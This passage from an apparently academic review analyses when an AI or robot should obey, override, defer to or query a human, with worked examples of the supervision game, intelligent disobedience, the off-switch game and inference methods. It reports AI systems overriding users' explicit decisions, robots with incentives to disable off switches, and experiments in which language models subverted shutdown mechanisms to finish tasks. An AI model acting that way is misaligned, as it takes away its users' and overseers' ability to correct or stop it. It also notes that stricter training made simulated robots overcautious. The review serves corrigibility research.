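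We could add other people's interests to the robot's objective, or remove illegal actions from its options. The argument for Theorem 1 still works after the first change, since it only requires the robot to pick the action with the highest expected score. But the advantage then measures everyone's combined gain, and the owner can be worse off even when it is positive. Theorem 3 no longer holds, because the robot will sometimes override a perfectly rational owner. Her orders are evidence only about her own values, so the robot would have to learn other people's interests in some other way, and someone would have to decide how much those interests count.

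If the designers remove illegal actions instead, the guarantee fails whenever the order is one of those actions. They also need a rule for conflicts between constraints. *R-HTN* (2026) describes a planning agent whose built-in directives can lead it to depart from a user's command, such as a command to steal an item. When its directives conflict with each other, the current version picks one arbitrarily.

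A robot may also refuse an order because it knows something about the world that the person doesn't. A guide dog knows that its handler wants to cross the road, but it won't step out if it has seen a car coming. The noisy-choice model doesn't include mistakes that people make because they lack information.

Hornig and Mirsky (2026) model this situation in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*. A leader proposes actions, and a follower either allows or blocks each one. Blocking an action leaves everything as it was. An action can reach the goal, harm the leader, or do neither. The follower can tell all three kinds apart, but the leader can recognise only the actions that reach the goal. The leader scores +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for being harmed. The follower scores +1 for blocking a harmful action and −1 for blocking any other.

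With these payoffs, the follower's best strategy is to block harmful actions and allow those that reach the goal. If a safe path to the goal exists, optimal play reaches it in finite time, even though the follower earns nothing for getting there. But Hornig and Mirsky identify "safety traps", groups of states where no action reaches the goal and no harmless action leads out. Inside a trap, the follower can keep earning +1 for each harmful proposal it blocks, while the leader makes no progress toward the goal.

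The trap is attractive because the follower earns points for refusing. Milli and colleagues' robot earns only what the human earns, so it would have no reason to prefer a trap. This is a strength of scoring a robot by the human's reward, and we could keep it while giving the robot better information. The robot would then infer from the order where the human wants to go, and use its own knowledge of the traffic to work out how to get her there.

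*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) describes a guide robot that reasons in roughly this way. Its handler requests a turn that is safe, but the robot infers from the request that her route will end at a crossing she can't manage, so it proposes another route to the same destination. To do this, the robot must work out the plan behind the order and check it against a standing goal of keeping her safe. This inference is harder than the one in the supervision game, where the robot learns from an order only how the human values the currently available actions.

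Hornig and Mirsky assume that the follower never misjudges a hazard and that its surroundings don't change. They acknowledge that real systems make mistakes and might allow a harmful action.

### The value of being obeyed

The reward in the supervision game doesn't depend on whether the robot follows the human's order. If the robot overrides her and gets a slightly better result, then in the model this is a pure gain, however much she minds being overridden.

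In one of Mirsky's examples, a grammar checker finds a critical error in a legal document and suggests a correction. The user dismisses the suggestion, and the program makes the correction anyway. Mirsky presents this as a form of intelligent disobedience, and a posterior-mean robot would do the same if it assigned a high enough probability to the user having made a mistake. But many lawyers would object to software that changes a document after they have told it not to, even if the software is usually right.

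*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) reports that autonomy matters to users of AI systems, and cites research in which people reacted badly when they felt that a system threatened it. Better results might not make up for a loss of autonomy. Mirsky warns that disobedience that contradicts a person's intuition may erode their trust even when the outcome is good.

The model can account for a person's dislike of being overridden by subtracting $c$ units from her payoff for every override, whatever the result. The robot should then override only if it expects to gain more than $c$. In the 90% example with β = 0.5, it expects A to beat B by 1.07 units after she has ordered B, so it obeys if $c$ is larger than that. At β = 1 the expected gain is only 0.20, so any $c$ above 0.20 makes it obey. Theorem 1 still holds for the payoff with this term included, but Theorem 3 fails because a large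 enough $c$ makes blind obedience to an imperfect person optimal.

The robot cannot learn anything about $c$ from her orders, however, because in the model she gives the same orders whether she hates overrides or welcomes them. It would have to ask her, or learn from how she reacts after an override. The value of $c$ probably also depends on what is being overridden, since most people who let a phone correct their spelling would not let it change the amount on a bank transfer.

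Kuzmenko and Shvai set such penalties by hand in their simulation of robots that refuse unsafe commands. The robot earns reward for progress on the task and a bonus for refusing a command that was risky. It loses reward for safety violations, for blame, for each refusal, and when the simulated person's trust is too low or too high. They gave safety more weight than the task, and the task more weight than any social term.

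In the simulation, explaining a refusal helps to sustain trust. People who rated written scenarios found refusals that offered a safe alternative the most trustworthy. For example, a robot ordered to lift an overloaded crate might offer to fetch a dolly. The simulation models trust with coefficients fitted to those ratings, so its results reflect what people think of a robot in a written story. People might be less forgiving of a robot that had just refused them. Training methods that penalise violations more strictly also made the simulated robots overcautious.

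Some would reject any such trade-off because they think a competent adult is entitled to make her own mistakes. On this view, a robot that overrides her for her own good wrongs her even if she would have accepted the trade-off. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a robot that won't bring its owner a beer because he is an alcoholic. Inferring his reward doesn't clearly settle whether the robot should refuse, since the order may reflect what he wants now and conflict with what he wants for his life. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI that supports human flourishing, treats it as unresolved when a system may resist a person's stated preferences for her longer-term good, and who has the standing to define that good. The noisy-choice model settles the matter by assuming that θ is fixed and known to the person, and that any departure from it is an error.

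### Letting the human overrule a refusal

Several of these objections become less serious if the human can make the final decision. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that it is irresponsible not to allow this, at least in some situations. In their proposal, a machine that refuses must give its reasons. Depending on those reasons, the user may be able to insist by showing that she has the authority and accepting liability for what follows. If the machine refused on legal or ethical grounds, she must first argue her case with it in a structured dialogue.

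| Reason for refusing | Example | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | There is no food in the house for a sandwich | No |
| Danger to the user | A surgeon wants to take a risky approach | Yes |
| Danger to the surroundings | An industrial robot would endanger nearby workers | No |
| Danger to the machine | A taxi would damage itself off-road | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | A passenger wants an illegal U-turn | Yes |
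| Inefficiency | Another robot is due to clean the spill | In an emergency |

Under the proposal of Slavkovik and colleagues, the user can't overrule a refusal that protects nearby workers, because the workers haven't consented to the risk. The same reasoning should apply to many illegal orders, such as sending phishing emails, whose recipients haven't consented either. Yet the proposal would let the user insist on these orders if she accepts liability. This also contradicts the proposal of O'Keefe and colleagues, under which the agent refuses illegal orders however much its principal wants them carried out. Slavkovik and colleagues are not quite consistent about danger to the user either. They let her accept a risk to herself, but elsewhere in the paper they give the operator no choice when a guide robot refuses to lead its blind owner into the path of a car.

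The posterior-mean robot treats an order the human insists on as just a repeated order, and it will refuse again if it is confident enough. Giving the human a binding right to overrule the robot prevents this. If the robot's beliefs are correct, that right can only lower the expected reward, because the robot must sometimes take an action it correctly expects to be worse. The right limits the damage when those beliefs are wrong. The robot can't tell from its own calculations which case it is in, so the choice between the two designs depends mostly on how far we trust the prior and the model of the human.

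Mirsky proposes that a robot's human designers keep ultimate control, for example by setting the thresholds at which a surgical robot acts on its own in an emergency. This protects against a robot that rewrites its own rules, but it doesn't help a surgeon or patient who disagrees with those rules at the time.

Even a user who can overrule the robot may have little control in practice. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a study of how people interact with language models, argues that having the final choice over what an assistant produces doesn't by itself give a person control over the resulting action. The right to overrule a car that refuses to take an exit is of little use to a passenger who learns of the refusal only after the car has passed the exit.

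## Deferring and asking for confirmation before acting

A passenger's right to overrule a car is most useful before the car acts. A robot can allow this by deferring, which means proposing an action and letting a person approve or stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a robot that could bypass this check would choose to accept it. They were concerned that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to disable its off switch. For example, a robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off.

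### The off-switch game

In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human, where $U$ may be negative. She knows $U$, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the switch, which yields $U$. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer to her, which yields $U$ if she allows the action and 0 if she stops it. The robot's objective is to do what is best for her, so both have the same payoff.

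Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that she allows an action worth $U$. The robot's incentive to defer is the expected reward from deferring minus that of its best alternative:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

A perfectly rational person allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. Deferring to her therefore keeps the positive values of $U$ and replaces the negative ones with 0. By Theorem 1 of the paper, deferring to her is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks $U$ could be positive or negative.

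*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 10. If the assistant asks first, Alice says yes with 60% probability, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the assistant still gains by asking, but very little.

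The result requires that her decision depend on $U$ and that the robot be uncertain about $U$. If she pressed the switch with a fixed probability whatever the action was worth, deferring would yield only a fraction of $\mathbb{E}[U]$, and the robot could never gain by it. If the robot knew $U$ exactly, it would learn nothing from her decision and could only lose if she made a mistake, so it would have no reason to defer to anyone who isn't perfectly rational.

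### Deferring to someone who makes mistakes

A Boltzmann-rational human allows the action with probability $\pi(U)=1/(1+e^{-\beta U})$. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that its action is worth +2, and the action is otherwise worth −2. Acting at once then has an expected value of 1.60, while the value of deferring depends on β.

| β | Chance that she decides correctly | Value of deferring | Robot's choice |
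|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 1.26 | Acts |
| 1 | 88% | 1.56 | Acts |
| 1.10 | 90% | 1.60 | Indifferent |
| 2 | 98% | 1.76 | Defers |
| ∞ | 100% | 1.80 | Defers |

The switch falls at β = 1.10, the same threshold at which this robot starts to obey an order that contradicts its belief. Deferring and acting lead to different results only if she stops the robot, so the difference in their expected rewards is

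$$\mathbb{E}[\text{defer}]-\mathbb{E}[\text{act}]=-P(\text{stop})\;\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{stop}]$$

A robot that favours acting gains from deferring exactly when an order to stop would convince it that its action is harmful. It therefore defers to people whose order to stop it would have obeyed anyway, and bypasses the switch for those it would have overridden. The off-switch game adds no protection beyond the robot's willingness to obey, though it explains why a robot that would obey wouldn't tamper with the switch in advance.

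Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about $U$. A robot that could learn about $U$ another way might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

Their Theorem 2 covers a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

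Here $C$ means that she overrules what the robot would have done by itself. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, and $C$ means that she stops it. The slope $\pi'(U)$ is the rate at which her probability of allowing the action rises with its value. The proof uses a property of the normal distribution, $\mathbb{E}[U\pi(U)]=\mu\,\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)]+\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]$. Subtracting μ, the value of acting at once, gives the two terms of the theorem.

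The first term is the covariance between the action's value and the human's permission, so it captures the benefit of her stopping the actions that should be stopped. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections came just as often but at random. For a Boltzmann-rational human, $\pi'=\beta\,\pi(1-\pi)$. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is largest when she is equally likely to allow or stop the action, and it is close to zero when the robot can predict her answer.

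The first three rows below use a normal belief with the same mean (1.6) and standard deviation (1.2) as the 90% example. The last row doubles the standard deviation.

| σ | β | First term | Second term | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1.2 | ∞ | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2.4 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.20 |

In the first three rows, a higher β helps almost entirely through the second term, because she stops fewer good actions. In the last row, she is no more reliable than in the first, but the robot is less certain that its action is good, so it defers.

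With σ = 1.2, the robot starts to defer at a β of about 2.2, twice the threshold in the 90% example, even though it gives the action nearly the same chance of being harmful (9% instead of 10%). The threshold is higher because a harmful action does less harm on average under the normal belief, 0.56 units instead of 2, so the human has less harm to prevent and is more likely to overlook it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, so σ is small, and the child's β is close to zero. The first term nearly vanishes, so the car should not offer the child an off switch. They add that the argument depends on the child's limited reasoning and wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

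### The cost of too much uncertainty

Making a robot less sure than the evidence warrants makes it defer more readily, but can lower its average reward. If the 90% robot gave its action only a 60% chance of being good, its threshold for deferring would fall from 1.10 to 0.20. It would then defer to a person with a β of 0.5 and earn 1.26 on average, when acting would have earned 1.60.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this choice with a designer who knows how $U$ varies among customers and a robot that gets a noisy observation of what its own customer wants. The robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the correct Bayesian posterior. Uncertainty beyond that strengthens its incentive to defer but lowers the value it creates, and value falls faster when the robot has more actions to choose from. They conclude that a robot is hard to correct if it is overconfident and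 ineffective if it is underconfident.

Unlike real designers, the simulated designer knows the true distribution of preferences. If real designers suspect that the robot's prior is wrong, some extra uncertainty could protect against that error enough to outweigh its drawbacks. The simulation doesn't establish how much extra uncertainty would be justified.

### Other accounts of why she errs

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, object that the original analysis isn't fully game-theoretic, because game theory assumes rational players. They make the human rational by treating her mistakes as the result of different goals. With some probability she maximises her utility, and otherwise she is "anti-rational" and minimises it, but the robot doesn't know which.

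In their model, five numbers determine what the robot should do: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that she is rational in each case. The robot should act rather than defer when the value she would lose by stopping good actions exceeds the harm she would prevent by stopping bad ones. The published theorem and corollary contain sign and subscript errors, but the theorem's proof gives the correct expression for the value of deferring. In the 90% example, the robot defers if she decides correctly more than 90% of the time, which agrees with the table above.

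In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) call it counterintuitive to model human error as a person sometimes trying to harm herself. With only two options, this doesn't affect the numbers, because a person who errs picks the worse option whether she does so by accident or on purpose. With three or more options, accidental and deliberate errors would differ, since most accidents don't lead to the worst option.

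The claim that five numbers suffice for any pattern of errors is a more serious problem. The formula multiplies the probability of a mistake by the average value of the action, which is correct only if she is equally likely to err about large and small values of the same sign. But a Boltzmann-rational person errs mostly when little is at stake. For the normal belief in the first row of the table, the five-number formula gives an incentive of −0.26 instead of −0.15, so it understates the value of consulting her. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) simplifies further, using only the probability that the human is rational and the probability that the robot's preferred action is right. This makes the robot's choice between trusting her and trusting itself very clear, but it leaves out the stakes.

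Benavoli and colleagues also object that Wängberg and colleagues' robot never learns what the human prefers. In their version, the human first sends the robot a set of comparisons between options, which it uses to estimate her utility function before it acts, defers or does nothing. In their running example, the robot learns how much butter she likes in a risotto from comparisons such as "6.5 units are better than 3.5", and must decide whether to make a new recipe or ask her first. They assume that her errors of judgement are normally distributed, instead of the Gumbel errors behind the Boltzmann formula, and reach the same conclusions as the original paper. If she is rational, deferring is always optimal for an uncertain robot. If she makes mistakes, a robot without uncertainty should never defer, and an uncertain one should defer only if the expected gain is large enough.

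They tested this in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility never deferred. Three robots that kept an approximate posterior sometimes deferred, and the quality of the approximation made little difference. The maximum-likelihood robot also acts on a single estimate of θ, so it too calculates no benefit from asking a person who might answer wrongly.

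In a second version, Benavoli and colleagues replace the random errors with a limit on the differences the person can detect. She can't choose between two options that differ by less than this limit. Her mistakes are no longer random, but the main conclusion still holds. Unless she can tell all the options apart, the robot has a reason to defer only if it is uncertain. This result depends partly on an extra assumption, a small penalty for an undecided answer. Without that penalty, deferring to an undecided person would have no downside under the more lenient of their two decision rules.

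*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by the same authors, proves that a person who has to choose between options she finds incomparable will look boundedly rational to the robot, since she may choose differently each time. This gives the noisy-choice model a new justification, but it also means that a low β can reflect indecision rather than error. Someone who can't rank a quiet job against a well-paid one, and orders first one and then the other, hasn't made a mistake that a robot could correct. If the robot overrode her because she seemed unreliable, it would impose a ranking she doesn't have.

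### Objections to the argument for deferring

Theorem 1 resembles a 1967 result by the statistician I. J. Good, who proved that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. Neth argues that this support is weaker than it looks, because Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn, because the evidence could be misleading. An agent that doubts whether it will update correctly may also prefer not to learn, and any real machine should have such doubts, since exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

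Neth considers it reasonable to avoid building such agents but sees a drawback, because many people are themselves averse to risk and might want an assistant that shares their attitude.

Neth's second objection is that the robot may misread the answer, for instance by mishearing a yes as a no. This matters more the surer the robot is before it asks. If the hotel is worth between −40 and 60, the assistant should still ask unless it misreads more than about 31% of answers. If the range is −10 to 90, that threshold falls to about 1.2%. The theorem holds for robots that are almost certain, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress, but for them a very small chance of misreading the answer is enough to undo it. This objection fits within the original framework, since a misheard answer has the same effect as a mistaken one. The objection about valuing information falls outside the framework, because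 it would apply even if Alice never erred and the assistant heard her perfectly.

Another problem arises when the robot knows things that the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has to delete some files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Matching code has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, for a payoff of -5, while old code fails harmlessly on the new system, for a payoff of -1.

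If the assistant always defers, the human's best response is to stop it on the old system and allow it on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and defers only when it has new code, the average payoff rises to 1.75. The human is perfectly rational and has the same payoff as the assistant, but it should still sometimes act without asking her, because she would have to decide without knowing which code it has.

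If the assistant could tell the human everything it observes, it could always defer safely. But Garber and colleagues prove that in some games the assistant defers less once it can send a limited message, or once the human is better informed. A robot that used the noisy-choice model to interpret the human's uninformed decisions would mistake her lack of information for carelessness.

Some researchers would rather a robot's willingness to stop did not depend on what it infers from the human. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points to a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for an agent that has no preference between longer and shorter runs of activity, and so has no reason to resist shutdown even if it is certain of its objective. *The Oversight Game* (2025) leaves the human's reward function aside and asks when to use limited human oversight. In their later paper, Benavoli and colleagues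 give shutdown instructions lexical priority, so that no gain on any other task can outweigh an instruction to stop.

Such a robot would also stop for the toddler. Lexical priority protects against a robot that is wrongly sure of itself, but it also prevents the robot from discounting an unreliable order, so the designers would have to decide in advance who may press the switch.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* reaches an intermediate position. Its robot protects people's power to reach their goals and forms no beliefs about what those goals are. For most settings of the model, this robot lets a person pause it but disables any button that would destroy it, because she would then lose its help permanently. In one numerical example, the robot keeps even the pause button available only if the chance that she will pause it at any step is below about one in eleven.

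The off-switch game describes what an ideal assistant would have reason to do, and it isn't clear how much of this applies to current AI systems. No one has shown that today's language models reason that way, and Neth notes that nothing in their transformer architecture obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over user instructions.

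### Asking before obeying

A robot that doubts an order can ask the human to confirm it before deciding whether to obey or override it. Suppose the robot in the two-action example is 90% sure that A is better by 2 units, and the human orders B. If the robot asks, she chooses again with the same β and independent noise, and the robot updates on her answer. The last column gives the expected gain from asking once, before subtracting any penalty for asking.

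| β | Belief in A after she orders B | Choice without asking | Gain from asking once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | Overrides | 0 |
| 1 | 0.55 | Overrides | 0.66 |
| 1.10 | 0.50 | Indifferent | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.14 | Obeys | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.02 | Obeys | 0.04 |

A question is useful only if some answer would change what the robot does. At β = 0.5, asking once is pointless because the robot would still prefer A after she confirmed B. Two questions could change its choice, but together they are worth only 0.14 units. At β = 2, the robot would obey without asking, but a question may still reveal that she ordered B by mistake. The gain from asking is greatest near the threshold, where the robot is nearly indifferent between obeying and overriding. If she orders A, which the robot already believed to be better, it has no reason to ask at any β.

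A robot following this rule would ask about few orders, mainly surprising ones, and about even fewer if asking carried a penalty. Garber and colleagues cite a proof by Freedman and Gleave (2022) that the main results of the off-switch game hold only if getting human feedback carries no penalty. Benavoli and colleagues find that if asking carries any penalty, a robot that is certain of a person's utility shouldn't defer to her, even if she is perfectly rational.

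The gains in the table also assume that she thinks again before answering. If she just clicks "yes" half the time, the gain at β = 1 falls from 0.66 to 0.23. A robot that asks too often may teach her to confirm without reading.

Heitzig and Potham, who wrote *A Fair Objective*, derive a different rule for their power-protecting robot. It expects a human to want either A or B, and to make a mistake with a fixed probability ε each time she gives or confirms an order. The robot commits to acting once she has given an order and confirmed it $k-1$ times. If she fails to confirm at any point, she starts again. Each step of delay multiplies the value of reaching her goal by a discount factor γ, so the robot looks for the $k$ that maximises

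$$\frac{\gamma^k(1-\varepsilon)^k}{1-\gamma^k\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^k-\varepsilon^k\right]}$$

The numerator is the discounted probability that she gets all $k$ inputs right on the first attempt. The bracket is the probability that her inputs disagree, in which case she starts over. With a 10% mistake rate and a discount factor of 0.99, the formula gives the following.

| Confirmations after the order | Chance of ending with the wrong action | Discounted chance of getting what she wants |
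|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.891 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.964 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.958 |
| 3 | 0.02% | 0.941 |

Heitzig and Potham report that asking for one confirmation is best, because it removes most of the mistakes and the delay from a second would outweigh its benefit. A higher error rate doesn't always justify more confirmations. By the formula behind this result, the robot should obey at once if the human errs 1% of the time, ask for two confirmations at 30%, and go back to one at 48%, because someone that erratic often fails to confirm an order they meant.

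Their robot eventually obeys the human's order, however unwise it looks, because otherwise she could never reach the goal behind it. Even when the order isn't a mistake, the robot has reason to delay irreversible actions, because she can still change her mind while it waits.

But with a fixed error rate, the robot asks for as many confirmations before switching on a lamp as before deleting a photo archive, provided that the mistake rate and the discount factor are the same. It also asks as often about an order it expected as about a bizarre one. A robot that infers her preferences can save its questions for orders that seem out of character. However, it needs a prior and a value of β, and if either is wrong, it may fail to ask about the order that most needed checking.

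## How the method of inference changes obedience

A robot that acts on the posterior mean of θ depends on its prior and on the β it assumes, and either can be wrong. It can reduce that dependence by estimating θ differently. The maximum-likelihood robot does so by ignoring the prior, while the maximum a posteriori (MAP) robot keeps the prior but acts on the single most probable θ.

### Three robots, one order

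The three robots can respond differently to the same order. The table shows what each does at β = 0.5 after a first order for B. In both rows, the robot starts 90% sure that A is better by 2 units. In the second row, the car in the snow, B is better by 10 units if the robot is wrong.

| If A is not better | Posterior mean | MAP | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is better by 2 | Overrides | Overrides | Obeys |
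| B is better by 10 | Obeys | Overrides | Obeys |

We can write the first row with a single feature, which is +1 for A and −1 for B, and a θ of either +1 or −1. The order for B has a probability of 0.27 if θ is +1 and 0.73 if θ is −1. The maximum-likelihood robot uses only these two probabilities, so it picks −1 and obeys. The other two robots also use the prior, which favours +1 by 9 to 1, and the order isn't strong enough evidence to outweigh it. The posterior mean of θ is 0.54, which still favours A.

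In the second row, the car still gives A a 71% probability after the order. The MAP car treats A as certain and keeps driving. The posterior-mean car compares 0.71 × 2 with 0.29 × 10 and hands over control. It would hand over to anyone with a β above 0.13, but the MAP car would do so only for a β above 1.04, because its choice doesn't take into account how much worse one mistake would be than the other.

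Milli and colleagues state in part (c) of their Theorem 4 that a robot with a prior may refuse an undominated first order, and that the MAP robot may refuse one that the posterior-mean robot follows. They omit the counterexamples for lack of space, but these two rows supply them.

### The case for the most probable reward

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend the MAP estimate because the posterior mean, they argue, averages over all reward functions, including infinitely many that conflict with what the person did. In their example, five states form a row, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. An agent can try to move right, which works 60% of the time and otherwise takes it left, or it can jump to the left end. Trying to move right is always best. After seeing the best action in every state, a robot that uses the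 posterior mean still jumps when it is at the left end, while one that uses the MAP estimate tries to move right in every state.

The prior in this example helps the MAP estimate. Choi and Kim centre normal distributions on the true rewards but allow only rewards between 0 and 1, so the truth is the most probable point of the prior, while the prior's averages for the two ends are about 0.47 and 0.54. Even with a uniform prior, the MAP robot is right everywhere and the posterior-mean robot errs in two states. Both results are consistent with the optimality of the posterior mean, because it is optimal on average over all the rewards that the prior allows, and another estimate can do better for one particular reward.

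Choi and Kim also compare the two estimates in simulated grids. With the correct prior, MAP lost less reward than the posterior mean in all four settings where they report both. The closest result was 0.41 against 0.50, and the widest was 0.16 against 2.21. The posterior mean would do at least as well on average if it were computed exactly with a correct model of the demonstrator, but their demonstrator acted optimally instead of noisily, and they approximated the mean by random sampling. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that MAP is easier to compute than that it is the better estimate. Ramachandran and Amir warn that posteriors over rewards typically have several peaks, in which case the highest one represents them poorly, as it does for the car in the snow.

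### Why the maximum-likelihood robot obeys the first order

Parts (a) and (b) of Theorem 4 concern the maximum-likelihood robot. Suppose the first order $o$ is undominated, so that it is the best action under some θ\*. If we multiply θ\* by a growing constant, the differences in value between actions grow too, and the probability of the order approaches 1 without reaching it. So no θ maximizes the order's probability, and the maximum-likelihood estimate doesn't exist. Milli and colleagues fix this by limiting the length of θ to some large number $K$.

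1. If $K$ is large enough, some permitted multiple of θ\* gives the order a probability above one half.
2. The maximum-likelihood estimate gives the order at least that probability.
3. An action with a probability above one half is more probable than any other action, and in the noisy-choice model the most probable action is also the most valuable.
4. The order is therefore the best action under the estimate, and the robot executes it.

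How large $K$ must be depends on the situation. If a θ\* of length 1 puts the order ahead of each of the other $n-1$ actions by at least $g$, it is enough that

$$K>\frac{\ln(n-1)}{\beta g}$$

With ten actions and a β of 0.5, this is about $4.4/g$. No single $K$ works in every situation, because $g$ can be arbitrarily small when features vary continuously. A very large $K$ fails only when the order is barely undominated, meaning that no θ of length 1 puts it more than slightly ahead of every other action.

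Part (b) holds because a robot that acts on an estimate of θ never executes a dominated order, and the maximum-likelihood robot executes every undominated first order, so no such robot is more obedient to the first order than it is. In Milli and colleagues' standard simulations, the maximum-likelihood robot should obey practically every first order, because ten random actions described by ten features are all corners of the shape they span, and each is therefore the best action for some θ. Milli and colleagues also use this obedience to first orders to test whether a robot's model lacks a feature.

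The guarantee doesn't extend to later orders. If a person faces the same choice three times and orders A twice and then B, the maximum-likelihood robot overrides the third order because the person has ordered A more often. A robot whose prior strongly favoured B would obey that order.

### Why a wrong β can leave the action unchanged

With linear rewards, the logarithm of the probability of all her orders is

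$$\ell(\theta)=\sum_i\Big[\beta\,\theta^{\top}\phi_i(o_i)-\ln\sum_a\exp\big(\beta\,\theta^{\top}\phi_i(a)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\phi_i(a)$ is the features of action $a$ in round $i$. The coefficient β appears only in the product $\eta=\beta\theta$. The robot finds the same best $\hat\eta$ whatever β it assumes, then divides by that β to estimate θ. If $\hat\eta$ is (1, −2), a robot that assumes a β of 0.5 estimates θ as (2, −4), and one that assumes 2 estimates it as (0.5, −1). The second estimate is a quarter of the first, so both robots rank actions in the same order and act identically. This is part (a) of Milli and colleagues' Theorem 5. They suggest that this result may explain why maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which amounts to fixing β at 1, works well in practice.

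Orders alone can't separate β from the scale of θ, however many the robot sees, because a person with strong preferences who chooses carelessly can give the same orders, with the same probabilities, as someone with weak preferences who chooses carefully.

Economists who estimate preferences from people's choices face the same problem. *Nested logit* (2026) covers models with a tree of noise scales and explains that the analyst must fix exactly one of them, however many levels the tree has. Analysts usually fix the scale of the noise. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) describes an equivalent alternative, fixing the weight on one attribute and estimating the scale. For example, a car's designer could define a minute of travel time as one unit of reward and then estimate β from the passenger's orders. This only works for passengers who care about travel time, and the resulting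 β is of little use for comparing two people who value a minute differently.

A prior also fixes the units, because it specifies how large θ is likely to be. This is why the posterior-mean robot is not robust to a wrong β (Theorem 5(b)). In the 90% example, the robot overrides a first order for B if it assumes β is 0.5 and obeys if it assumes β is 2. This sensitivity can fade with experience. If the prior gives some weight to every θ and the person is noisily rational, the posterior concentrates around a rescaled version of the true θ, which leads to the same actions as the true θ.

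### Bounds and short lists of candidates

The proof of Theorem 5 requires every multiple of θ to be available as an estimate. The limit $K$ in Theorem 4 interferes with this, because limiting the length of θ to $K$ limits the length of η to $\beta K$.

In the example of the passenger who asks for a moderate speed, suppose the slow, moderate and fast settings now score 0, 2 and 3 on speed, and 0, 0.5 and 0 on fuel economy. Her order is now undominated, because moderate speed is best if she cares mainly about economy. Suppose also that θ can have a length of at most 1. A maximum-likelihood robot that assumes a β of 0.5 infers that economy matters to her about 3.1 times as much as speed. Moderate speed is best only if this ratio exceeds 2, so the robot obeys. A robot that assumes a β of 0.2 infers a ratio of about 1.8 and drives fast. The robot's choice changes at a β of about 0.25.

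A looser limit would make both robots obey. But even a loose limit has some influence early on, because the estimate is at the limit for as long as some θ makes all her orders uniquely best. During that time, the assumed β can still affect what the robot does in new situations. The robot's behavior doesn't depend on β at all only once her orders contradict each other enough for an estimate to exist without a limit.

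Considering only a finite list of candidates causes a more lasting problem. Suppose the car in the snow considers two hypotheses, that driving on is better by 2 or that handing over is better by 10. Faced with the same choice three times, the driver orders the car to drive on once and then to hand over twice. If the car assumes a β below about 0.19, maximum likelihood favours handing over. If it assumes 0.5, it drives on, although two of the three orders were to hand over. At that β, a person with 10 units at stake would almost never order the wrong action, so the car treats the single order to drive on as very strong evidence that only 2 units are at stake.

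More orders won't necessarily correct this. A car that assumes a β of 0.5 will hand over in the long run only if more than 78% of its orders are to do so. A driver with a true β of 0.1, for whom handing over is better by 10, gives that order 73% of the time, so the car will almost certainly end up refusing her and keep refusing her.

Theorem 4 can also fail with a finite list. Suppose the human orders an action that is barely the best of three nearly equal actions under one hypothesis. She would then order it about a third of the time. Under the other hypothesis, it is barely second best and the third action is terrible, so she would order it almost half the time. Maximum likelihood picks the second hypothesis, and the robot overrides her first order even though it is undominated. The posterior-mean robot can also be the more obedient one. With the two candidates described earlier, for which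 the middle action is a good compromise, it executes a dominated order that the maximum-likelihood robot refuses.

### Sequential tasks and changing reliability

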